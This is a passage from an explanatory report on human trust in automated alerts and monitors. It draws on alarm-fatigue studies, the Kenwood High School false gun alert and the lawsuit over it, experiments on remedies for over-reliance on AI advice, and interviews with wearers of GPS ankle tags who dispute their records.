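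Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies that had no proper comparison with unaided people, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, close to the original figure. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

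The estimate also depends heavily on one research group, which produced the only two of the 12 studies that found an aid made performance worse. Both studies used similar flying tasks, and without them the data contain no crossover from help to harm. When people had only the aided task to do, they performed better with the aid in every comparison, including two where it was 67% reliable. The harm appeared when people also had other tasks, as staff on a hospital ward usually do.

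A more basic problem is that "reliability" here means overall accuracy. By that measure, the breathing monitor is 99% accurate, far above 70%, although 91% of its alerts are false. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool's accuracy was above the whole confidence interval when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft that it correctly left alone, and below the whole interval when they counted none of them. They also tried to establish a minimum positive predictive value but couldn't.

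The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of results from some laboratory tasks in which failures were common. A hospital or school shouldn't use it to decide whether an alarm system is good enough.

### Do professionals ignore true alerts?

Air traffic controllers are a good test because some investigators have partly attributed aircraft collisions to the cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert flashes on a controller's screen when two aircraft are likely to come too close within about two or three minutes. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false overall, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

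Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts or that the centres responded more slowly. Controllers are right to leave a false alert unanswered. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they were not waiting for it. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also reports that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at centres with more false alerts.

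These results probably depend on controllers being able to watch the same aircraft on radar and judge a conflict for themselves. When a conflict was harder to picture, they relied more on the absence of alerts and complied less with the alerts they got. The alerts were also right more than half the time, a much better record than many alarm systems have. Because the comparison was between centres, those with many false alerts may also have had busier or more skilled staff.

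*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites earlier research that found about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, or more than one every two minutes, with over 80% requiring no action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that estimates of that share in earlier studies range from about 72% to 99%. An alarm that requires no action isn't always false. For example, a monitor may correctly detect a drop in a patient's oxygen level, but the level recovers within seconds and the nurse has nothing to do.

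Staff widely report alarm fatigue, a loss of sensitivity to alarms that can develop after hearing many of them. In a survey of 92 intensive-care staff in São Paulo (*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*), 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These figures don't measure how often staff ignore alarms or whether the ignored alarms were true.

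*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed monitor alarms. The monitors produced 396,011 alarms in October and November 2023. About 340,000 were technical alarms, which usually mean that a sensor has come loose or lost its signal. The two larger departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, such as one for a dangerous heart rhythm, and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

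Staff responded more slowly as alarms became more frequent, but mostly to the less urgent ones, which suggests that they prioritize the alarms that worry them most. The typical response to a high-severity alarm took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms per hour, while the response to a low-severity alarm took one second longer for about every five. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 am to 350 in the afternoon. If the trend is a straight line, those 250 extra alarms would delay the response to a high-severity alarm by about 2 seconds and to a low-severity one by about 52 seconds.

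This is only partly reassuring. Staff took more than 33 seconds to respond to a quarter of high-severity alarms, and nearly 15 minutes or longer to respond to a quarter of low-severity ones. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true, so they couldn't establish whether any of the long delays involved patients in danger. Alarms also tend to be more frequent when staff have more patients, and a nurse busy with one patient will be late to another even if she trusts every alarm.

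Their interviews with 20 staff suggest that both things happen. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". A physician described a different problem, in which the whole team is responsible for an alarm and each person may think it is someone else's. Staff also said they rarely adjusted alarm limits for individual patients, so they kept hearing alarms they expected and didn't need.

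Responses can also change with work habits. In the 2026 intensive-care study *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times were about 15% to 23% shorter among nurses who had a reminder to follow good alarm practice. The comparison group's times did not improve, although the researchers assessed both groups against the same recommended practices.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

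Schools face an extreme version of this problem. So few of the people their cameras film are carrying guns that most gun alerts will be false. Omnilert, a US company, makes software that searches images from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland began using it in 2023 and has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and forwarded it to the district because it closely resembled a gun, the company said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district gave the rest of the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October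 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

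Officers drew their guns on the four students and handcuffed them, but found no weapon. Under the district's procedure, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts. The principal and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". School officials said the principal hadn't known about the cancellation when she reported the alert, and that she should have contacted the central safety staff.

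Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the Kenwood alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text cancelling the alert, and that the principal noticed this text only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

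The district said it had trained administrators in person before turning the system on, but the inspector general couldn't verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the system and received no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training and had written that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt was lost before the police set out, since they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

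The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training senior school staff and police twice a year. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

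The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, attributing the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and saying that the software detects objects without using race or gender as an input. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's explanation rules out race as a direct input, but it doesn't by itself show that false alerts are equally common for everyone. Oximeters don't use race as an input either, yet they make larger errors on dark skin. Comparing how often the software wrongly flags students from different groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also questions whether the people who saw the image would have reacted the same way to a white student, which the finding about the software doesn't address.

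### What the students allege

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal and police officers. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures. No court had ruled on the allegations when news outlets reported the filing.

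The complaint says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The complaint also says that officials recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert, but that the principal later sent a screenshot to the school's police officer without acknowledging the cancellation, and the two then exchanged laughing texts. If the 90% rating is correct, it looks like a probability but may not be one, because fewer than 1% of all alerts needed the police. High ratings may be more reliable than low ones, but someone would have to check past alerts to find out.

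In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation, whereas the inspector general reported that she hadn't noticed it. If she knew about it, the main failure was her judgement, but if she didn't, much of the fault lies in a procedure that let her call the police without finding out. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

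The lawsuit cites the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. This slightly overstates the finding, which was that fewer than 1% required the police. An alert about a police officer's own gun, for example, would be correct but wouldn't require calling the police. The finding still shows that most alerts weren't emergencies.

The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert said it was sorry for what the students went through and would respond in court. It said its system sends anything that might be a gun to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that school staff had cancelled this alert within about two minutes, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In 2025 the superintendent had also said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check.

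### When human review fails

The district's safety staff checked the alert and quickly reached the right answer. Their decision didn't stop the police because other recipients could still act on the original alert. The lawyer says the county has 12 false alerts a day. If each went to 15 people, together they would receive about 66,000 a year. Even if they wrongly passed on only one in 10,000, the police would get six or seven needless calls a year. Adding recipients makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but it also gives more people a chance to act on a mistake. The district could reduce this risk by sending alerts first to the people who validate them, and to everyone else only after validation.

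The Kenwood case is nearly the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Fewer than 1% of earlier alerts had needed the police, yet this one brought several police cars. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, the complaint quotes an officer telling the students after the search that "AI is not the best". People can distrust a system and still act on its alerts when missing a real event would be terrible and someone else bears most of the harm of a false alarm. Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025) reports that a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon.

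A reviewer may also make the same mistake as the software. Omnilert's monitoring team approved the Kenwood image, and a spokesperson said that most people still thought it looked like a gun even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom the police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The district's staff also received a short video, which may have helped them. A second look at the same misleading picture adds less protection than it seems to, just as a second sensor does when it shares a cause of failure with the first.

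Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida went into lockdown after detection software supplied by ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The company's human analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying the school or police, but that review failed. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school district wouldn't say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat, and that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how many false alerts its analysts catch for each one they let through.

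Human review can't help when the system raises no alert. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a fellow student and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville, which was running Omnilert at the time. The system raised no alert because, as the company confirmed to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, he did not show the gun in view of any camera running the software. Omnilert has since recommended turning on detection for every suitable camera, but this can help only where a gun is visible, and even then the response may come too late. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, while the reviewers in Baltimore took at least a minute to decide.

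Reviewers can reliably reject false alerts and still have no way to learn how many guns the software misses. ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts see no live camera feeds and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

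## What helps people question a system without rejecting it?

Someone who challenges a monitoring system more often will catch more of its errors, but will probably also overrule it more often when it is right. A remedy for over-trust can therefore look successful while people's decisions get worse. To find out whether the remedy works, a study has to count how often people reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

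### How to score a remedy

Suppose a monitor sorts patients into those who need a doctor and those who don't, and is right in 160 of 200 cases. A nurse can follow each output or choose the opposite. She follows 95% of the 160 correct outputs and reverses 20% of the 40 wrong ones, so she gets 152 + 8 = 160 cases right. She would have scored the same by following every output.

The hospital then considers two remedies. Posters warning that the monitor makes mistakes would make her more suspicious of all its outputs, so she would follow 85% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. A light that comes on when the signal is poor would help her tell correct outputs from wrong ones, so she would follow 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

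| | No remedy | General suspicion | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 152 of 160 | 136 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 8 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All challenges | 16 | 36 | 40 |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Cases right | 160 | 148 | 168 |

Both remedies more than double the number of challenges and catch more errors, but only better discrimination improves calibration. This monitor gives four correct outputs for every wrong one, so a remedy raises the score only if the share of wrong outputs that people follow falls more than four times as much as the share of correct outputs they follow. For a monitor that is right 99% of the time, it must fall more than 99 times as much. General suspicion therefore does the most harm with very reliable systems, which are also the ones people tend to stop checking.

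The score counts following a wrong output and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. General suspicion catches 4 more errors but causes 16 more needless rejections, so it is still worthwhile if the first mistake is more than four times as bad as the second. It also does less harm if a challenge leads to a check instead of an immediate reversal. If the check is always right, general suspicion finds 4 more errors for 20 more checks, while better discrimination finds 16 more errors for 24 more checks.

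### Showing confidence and reasons

A confidence or signal-quality display is meant to improve discrimination directly by marking the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the earlier oxygen example, 92 of 100 errors came from the fifth of readings taken on cold or restless patients, and a good indicator would flag those readings for the nurse. A graded alarm does the same for alerts, for example by using one tone for a possible event and another for a likely one.

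The experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed had mixed results. In one, information about an automated car's uncertainty helped people supervising it in a driving simulator calibrate their trust when it became less reliable in snow. In another, reliability figures updated during the task worked better than a fixed figure. But in a third, showing users the probability of each possible answer did not help. People also took longer to adjust their trust to graded alarms than to on-off ones, and uncertainty displays increased workload in some studies.

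The indicator can be wrong too. Suppose it marks 50 of the 200 outputs as doubtful, and the nurse reverses all 50. If they include 30 of the 40 errors, she gets 170 cases right. If the indicator is no better than chance, they include 10 errors, and she gets 130 right. The survey reports that unreliable uncertainty cues led to over-trust in one study. In another, people soon ignored a false reliability figure and relied on the performance they observed, but a nurse who seldom learns whether a reading was right has little observed performance to rely on.

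An explanation gives users a reason to accept or reject an output, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that most influenced it. This can help users who can recognise a bad reason. In the survey, visual explanations improved calibration in one experiment, while explanations of individual outputs had no effect in another. In a third, explanations helped only with unreliable systems, and harder tasks reduced their benefit. One study found that giving people more information about how a system worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

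An explanation may also look sensible when the data behind it are wrong. If an oximeter displayed the ratio of red to infrared light behind each reading, a nurse still would not know that the patient's skin had shifted the ratio.

### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a system's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. For example, a system can delay its suggestion or require users to commit to their own answer first. Users who already have an answer are more likely to notice when the system's answer conflicts with it.

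*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several such designs online with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI system gave suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main ingredient but still presented a ranked list of replacements with estimates of flavour and carbohydrate.

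| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that when it was right, forcing lowered the share of right ingredients from about 72% to 67%. Because correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, forcing could raise overall accuracy only if the gain on wrong suggestions was more than three times the loss on correct ones. It was nearly four times, which left an overall gain of about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. Forcing would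 be much more valuable in work where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations alone (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less. A hospital that chose a design by staff preference might therefore pick one that helps staff catch fewer errors. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. Their share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be chance.

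The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would keep making the effort over months of shifts. The method also works only when people can make their own judgment first. A radiologist can read a scan before the software marks it, and a nurse can count breaths before looking at the monitor, but nobody can estimate by eye whether a patient's oxygen is 91% or 94%. Forcing someone to wait during an emergency could do more harm than an occasional wrong alarm.

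### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Telling people about a system's limits is easier than redesigning it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 UK adults who were not recruited for medical expertise. Each participant rated an AI system's output for 15 images of moles and skin cancers. The screen showed a score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a map of the areas that had influenced that score, and a reliability score for how familiar the image was to the AI. For example, a melanoma score of 98 could appear with a reliability score of 11, which meant that participants should treat the 98 with caution.

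Five groups received different introductions to the AI. One group saw no example outputs. Three others each saw two examples, which were both confident, both doubtful, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same mole could greatly change the AI's output.

Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. People who had learned about the AI's limits differed from those who had seen no examples only when rating individual outputs. For trust ratings, this difference was significant on three of the six measures. There was no reliable effect on general trust in the system. Confident and doubtful examples had similar effects. There was no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although attempts to model this directly failed.

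On average, the set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction they were given beforehand added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the outputs people encounter matter more than what they hear beforehand. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. If people give similar ratings whatever they see, those shown a set on which the AI does badly will appear poorly calibrated even though they reacted no differently from anyone else. Participants also never found out which outputs were right, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

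In an experiment covered by Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, telling people what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do reduced accidents with the less capable of two vehicles, even though it raised trust in both. Perhaps a limit is most useful when people can recognise the situations it applies to. A driver can see that it is snowing, but someone looking at a picture of a mole can't easily tell whether a slight blur has changed the system's score.

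Training can let people experience a system's failures as well as warn them that failures happen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 23 engineering students and a simulated life-support system like the one described earlier. This time the automated aid raised alarms as well as diagnosing faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers gave feedback on which faults the students had found.

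In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had met misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% and 18% failed to notice it. The warned students seem to have learned from a single miss during the test what they hadn't learned from the warning.

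The training did not help students catch a different failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check more when no alarm had sounded. A nurse trained only on false alarms may therefore remain just as willing to rely on a silent monitor, so she would need to practise with missed events as well.

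Students whose aid had missed faults during training looked up about a third more information while the aid was silent, so their better detection took extra work. The experiment doesn't show whether they also rejected more of the aid's correct output, or how long the effect lasts, because the test was on the same day as the training. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that failures affect people more strongly than good experience does, which should help the effect last. But in the coding experiment described earlier, people were more careful after a visible failure, and this seemed to fade after one task that went well. Training with an aid that misses one fault in five may also lead people to expect too many failures, because most monitors fail far less often.

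### Planted tests and manual practice

After training ends, planted tests keep people aware that the system can fail. Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag, then display a message saying it was a test. A hospital could similarly feed a monitor an occasional false signal and record whether anyone noticed.

Suppose a nurse's checks uncover a real fault once in 1,000 times, and the hospital plants a fault in every fiftieth check. She then has 21 faults to find in 1,000 checks instead of one, which gives her much more reason to keep looking. The hospital can also measure how many of the planted faults she misses. If she finds all 20, the rule of three supports the claim that she misses fewer than about 15% of such faults. To score her calibration, the hospital would also have to record how often she rejects correct output.

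The interventions that Wischnewski and colleagues list from the 96 papers they surveyed don't include planted tests, periodic manual work or second operators, so the case for using these to calibrate trust depends more on reasoning. Planted tests are partly a form of feedback, and the surveyed experiments on feedback had mixed results. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, or staff will learn to spot only the tests. And a planted alert could reach someone who doesn't know it is a test, just as the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School still led to a call to the police.

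Periodic manual work is meant to preserve the skill people need to check a system. Bainbridge (1983) explains that people who work out for themselves how to control an industrial plant form ideas about how it may behave and use them to find new strategies. People who only supervise have fewer chances to do this.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice made the aircraft's speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, which automation normally makes rare, and did not recover even though a stall warning was sounding. Analysts later worried that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. But lack of practice was at most part of the cause, because the crew also faced many other warnings that made the situation very hard to understand.

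In the earlier breathing-alarm example, an imperfect check cut the expected loss from 8.7 to about 2.3. If lack of practice made the nurse miss 40% of real events instead of 10%, and wrongly confirm 20% of false alarms instead of 5%, the expected loss with a check would be about 6.3. Checking would still be better than ignoring the alarm, but its benefit would shrink by more than half.

Manual practice also has a drawback, because people go without the system's help. In the meal experiment, participants chose the right ingredient in 42% of cases without AI and 56% with AI and explanations. Doing one case in ten by hand would have lowered their average by about 1.4 percentage points. A ward can limit the harm from this loss of accuracy by having staff practise on stable patients. A nurse who counts a patient's breaths before looking at the monitor keeps up her own skill and also tests the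 monitor.

### A second person or a second source

Asking a colleague to check is a common safeguard, but the colleague may make the same mistake. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested two-person crews in a flight simulation and found that a second person did not prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports similar results for teams.

Even two people who judge independently may add little if neither is good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In the earlier example of the monitor with 200 cases, two nurses might each follow 95% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones. If one objection is enough to reverse an output, together they catch about 14 errors instead of 8, but they also reject about 16 correct outputs instead of 8. Their score is about 159, slightly below one nurse's 160. If both must object, their score is about 161. In practice, they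 would probably catch fewer than 14 errors when one objection is enough, because people who see the same screen tend to agree for the same reasons.

An independent source of evidence can help much more. Suppose a second monitor is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The two monitors will disagree in 64 of the 200 cases, including 32 of the 40 that the first monitor gets wrong. If staff settle each disagreement with a reliable check and otherwise follow the first monitor, they get 192 cases right. If a shared cause makes both monitors wrong in 24 cases, the disagreements include only 16 of the first monitor's errors, and staff get only 176 cases right.

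The Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty was a source of independent evidence. A colleague can also provide independent evidence by judging before seeing the system's output, as when a second nurse counts a patient's breaths without knowing what the monitor shows. This requires extra equipment or staff time, plus the 64 checks needed to settle disagreements.

### Software that estimates the user's trust

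Most remedies treat all users alike, although some users trust a system too much and others too little. Adaptive software tries to detect which error a user is making and responds only when it finds one. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people received a cue when they relied on a system that was currently inaccurate, or declined to rely on one that was currently accurate. They outperformed people who saw the system's performance all the time.

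Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype that does this for a chatbot. It keeps two estimates, each between 0 and 1. One represents how trustworthy the chatbot is, and the other how much the user trusts it, judged from whether the user accepts its answers and from the user's own ratings. The software subtracts the first from the second:

gap = estimated user trust − estimated trustworthiness

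If the gap exceeds 0.06 to 0.08, the software warns the user to check the output carefully. If the gap is equally far below zero, the software displays a message that the chatbot generally performs well and that the user can rely on it.

Fifteen people used the prototype for hiring, financial or legal tasks with artificial data, producing 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher introduced flaws into some answers. When the software detected over-trust and showed only the standard warning, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. It also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 flaws or other drops in quality. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but it did so by raising the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness, so this doesn't show that people became more careful.

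The prototype also shows how hard it is to estimate the gap between users' trust and the system's trustworthiness. Its starting figure for trustworthiness, 0.925, was the underlying AI model's score on a general test of knowledge. Participants' estimated trust began between 0.54 and 0.75, so the software classed all 15 as under-trusting before they saw any answers. The software estimated trust mostly from whether people accepted answers, so it could mistake someone who checked an answer before accepting it for someone who accepted it blindly. At the intended thresholds, it would have called for a response on about 72% of steps, often enough to make people stop paying attention to it.

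The software couldn't detect the chatbot's errors by itself either. A researcher marked them by hand and decided when to step in. Ding and colleagues also say their study can't establish what caused the changes in trust. On a hospital ward, the software would need its own evidence that a reading was doubtful. A display could then show that evidence to the nurse, though a well-timed cue might make her more likely to notice it.

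### What organisations can change

A user's freedom to question a system also depends on the organisation's procedures. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar levels of automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles. An operator can identify each target by hand, approve targets that the system selects, or let the system fire automatically unless someone intervenes.

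The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default for the Patriot missile system because operators would have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training emphasised routine drills over judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, an operator had to approve firing and approved the wrong target. Requiring approval did little good when training had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

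The Navy gave people a larger role in Aegis. Several sailors help identify each target, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

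The Patriot operators followed wrong output, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct output. The cases illustrate the trade-off in the scoring example, but they can't show which approach would score better, because they happened 15 years apart in different kinds of combat and Kahn and colleagues don't report how often operators of either system made the right decision. The Vincennes crew may also have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

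Procedures also determine what people do when they can't check. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones might be faulty. If an aircraft sent no identifying reply, the manual told crews to send other aircraft to it. If time was short, they were to assume it was an enemy, even though the equipment might have failed. A hospital makes a similar choice when it decides whether staff must call the emergency team before checking an alarm.

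Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand and reviewing procedures whenever the technology changes. They describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because the controls on its automated steering might not prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they could skip.

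## How can the people being monitored dispute the data about them?

The person wearing the sensor is often the first to know that a monitoring system is wrong. If a man's ankle tag reports that he left home at 9 pm, he knows whether he did. His supervising officer doesn't know, but she has the record and decides what to do about it. He may not be able to see the location data behind the report, and he probably doesn't know how large the tag's errors usually are. He can't change the entry himself, so to dispute it he needs a review by someone who can.

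A person flagged for leaving home can't settle the matter by denying it, because someone who had gone out might deny it too. But an objection can still be evidence that the flag is wrong. Suppose a system flags 10,000 violations and 5% of the flags are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly flagged people object, and so do 5% of the rightly flagged people, there will be 300 objections to wrong flags and 475 to correct ones. About 39% of the disputed flags are then wrong. An officer who dismisses objections because the system is right 95% of the time is using the rate for all flags instead of the rate for disputed ones. If half of the rightly flagged people also objected, only about 6% of disputed flags would be wrong, and she would learn very little from a bare denial.

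### Learning the margins of an ankle tag

For *Living Inside the Black Box*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people who had been under electronic monitoring in China's community corrections system, which supervises offenders outside prison. Most had worn a GPS ankle device, for periods ranging from three months to more than two years. A position outside the permitted area, a missed check-in, a low battery or a lost signal could lead to questions from staff, a deduction of points or a warning. Wearers saw some feedback on the device or an app, but not the staff's screens or the rules for judging an ambiguous record.

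Some of the 24 people found records that contradicted what they had done. The system flagged people as late when they had arrived home on time. One man who had been walking around just outside his front door later discovered that the record put him slightly over the boundary. Nobody had told him that GPS positions drift. All 24 were unsure how staff would interpret their data, and being more careful didn't help, because even perfect behaviour could produce a bad record.

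Suppose a man's tag records his position every minute, and its error in the direction of the boundary has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If he spends a ten-hour night at home, 10 metres inside the boundary, the tag will record about 14 false crossings on average. If he is 20 metres inside, it will record about one in every 50 such nights. Software can ignore brief or shallow crossings, but a wearer who doesn't know whether it does can't tell if 10 metres is enough.

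Almost all the participants tried to find out for themselves. One stood still at the boundary to see whether the dot on his phone drifted outside. Another arrived a few minutes early and then a few minutes late at a less important check-in, and lost no points. A third fully charged her device and spent a day timing how long the battery lasted. Others compared notes at check-ins or let someone else take the risk. One man was too afraid of a heavier penalty to test anything.

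These experiments could show that a margin existed, but not that it was safe. If 60 independent positions include no false crossings, the rule of three rules out only false-crossing rates above about 5%. At one position a minute, that could still mean 30 false crossings in ten hours. Positions recorded a minute apart also tend to share errors, so an hour at the boundary provides less evidence than 60 independent tests. Leniency at an unimportant check-in is also weak evidence of leniency at an important one.

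Twenty of the 24 participants restricted themselves more than the rules required. They came home well before curfew and kept away from places they were allowed to go. One man walked ten extra minutes to avoid a permitted street near the boundary. Another had to wait on a hospital step because of the boundary itself, while his brother came down with news of a patient inside. The other four participants gained some freedom by working out how much leeway they had. One of them drew his safe area on a map and set his phone to vibrate near its edge. Three of the 20 cautious participants did something similar for the rules they had managed to test. Nearly three months after her device came off, one woman still planned where she could go and when to return.

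Meng and colleagues had no system logs and didn't interview officials, so they couldn't check whether the disputed records were wrong or whether the margins people inferred were right. They also found their first participants through corrections offices, and people in other countries may have different experiences. The study is still good evidence of how people behave when they can't predict what a record will show. One participant wondered whether the authorities kept the rules vague on purpose. The interviews don't show whether they did, but the vagueness made the permitted area smaller in practice than it was on the map.

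A supervisor can tell wearers how far recorded positions usually drift, and what to do about a lost signal, without publishing every enforcement threshold. Meng and colleagues recommend this kind of practical guidance, along with visible accuracy estimates and a way to contest ambiguous alerts. There is an argument for keeping some thresholds secret, since a wearer who knows exactly how much lateness staff forgive can use all of it.

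### When does the body know better?

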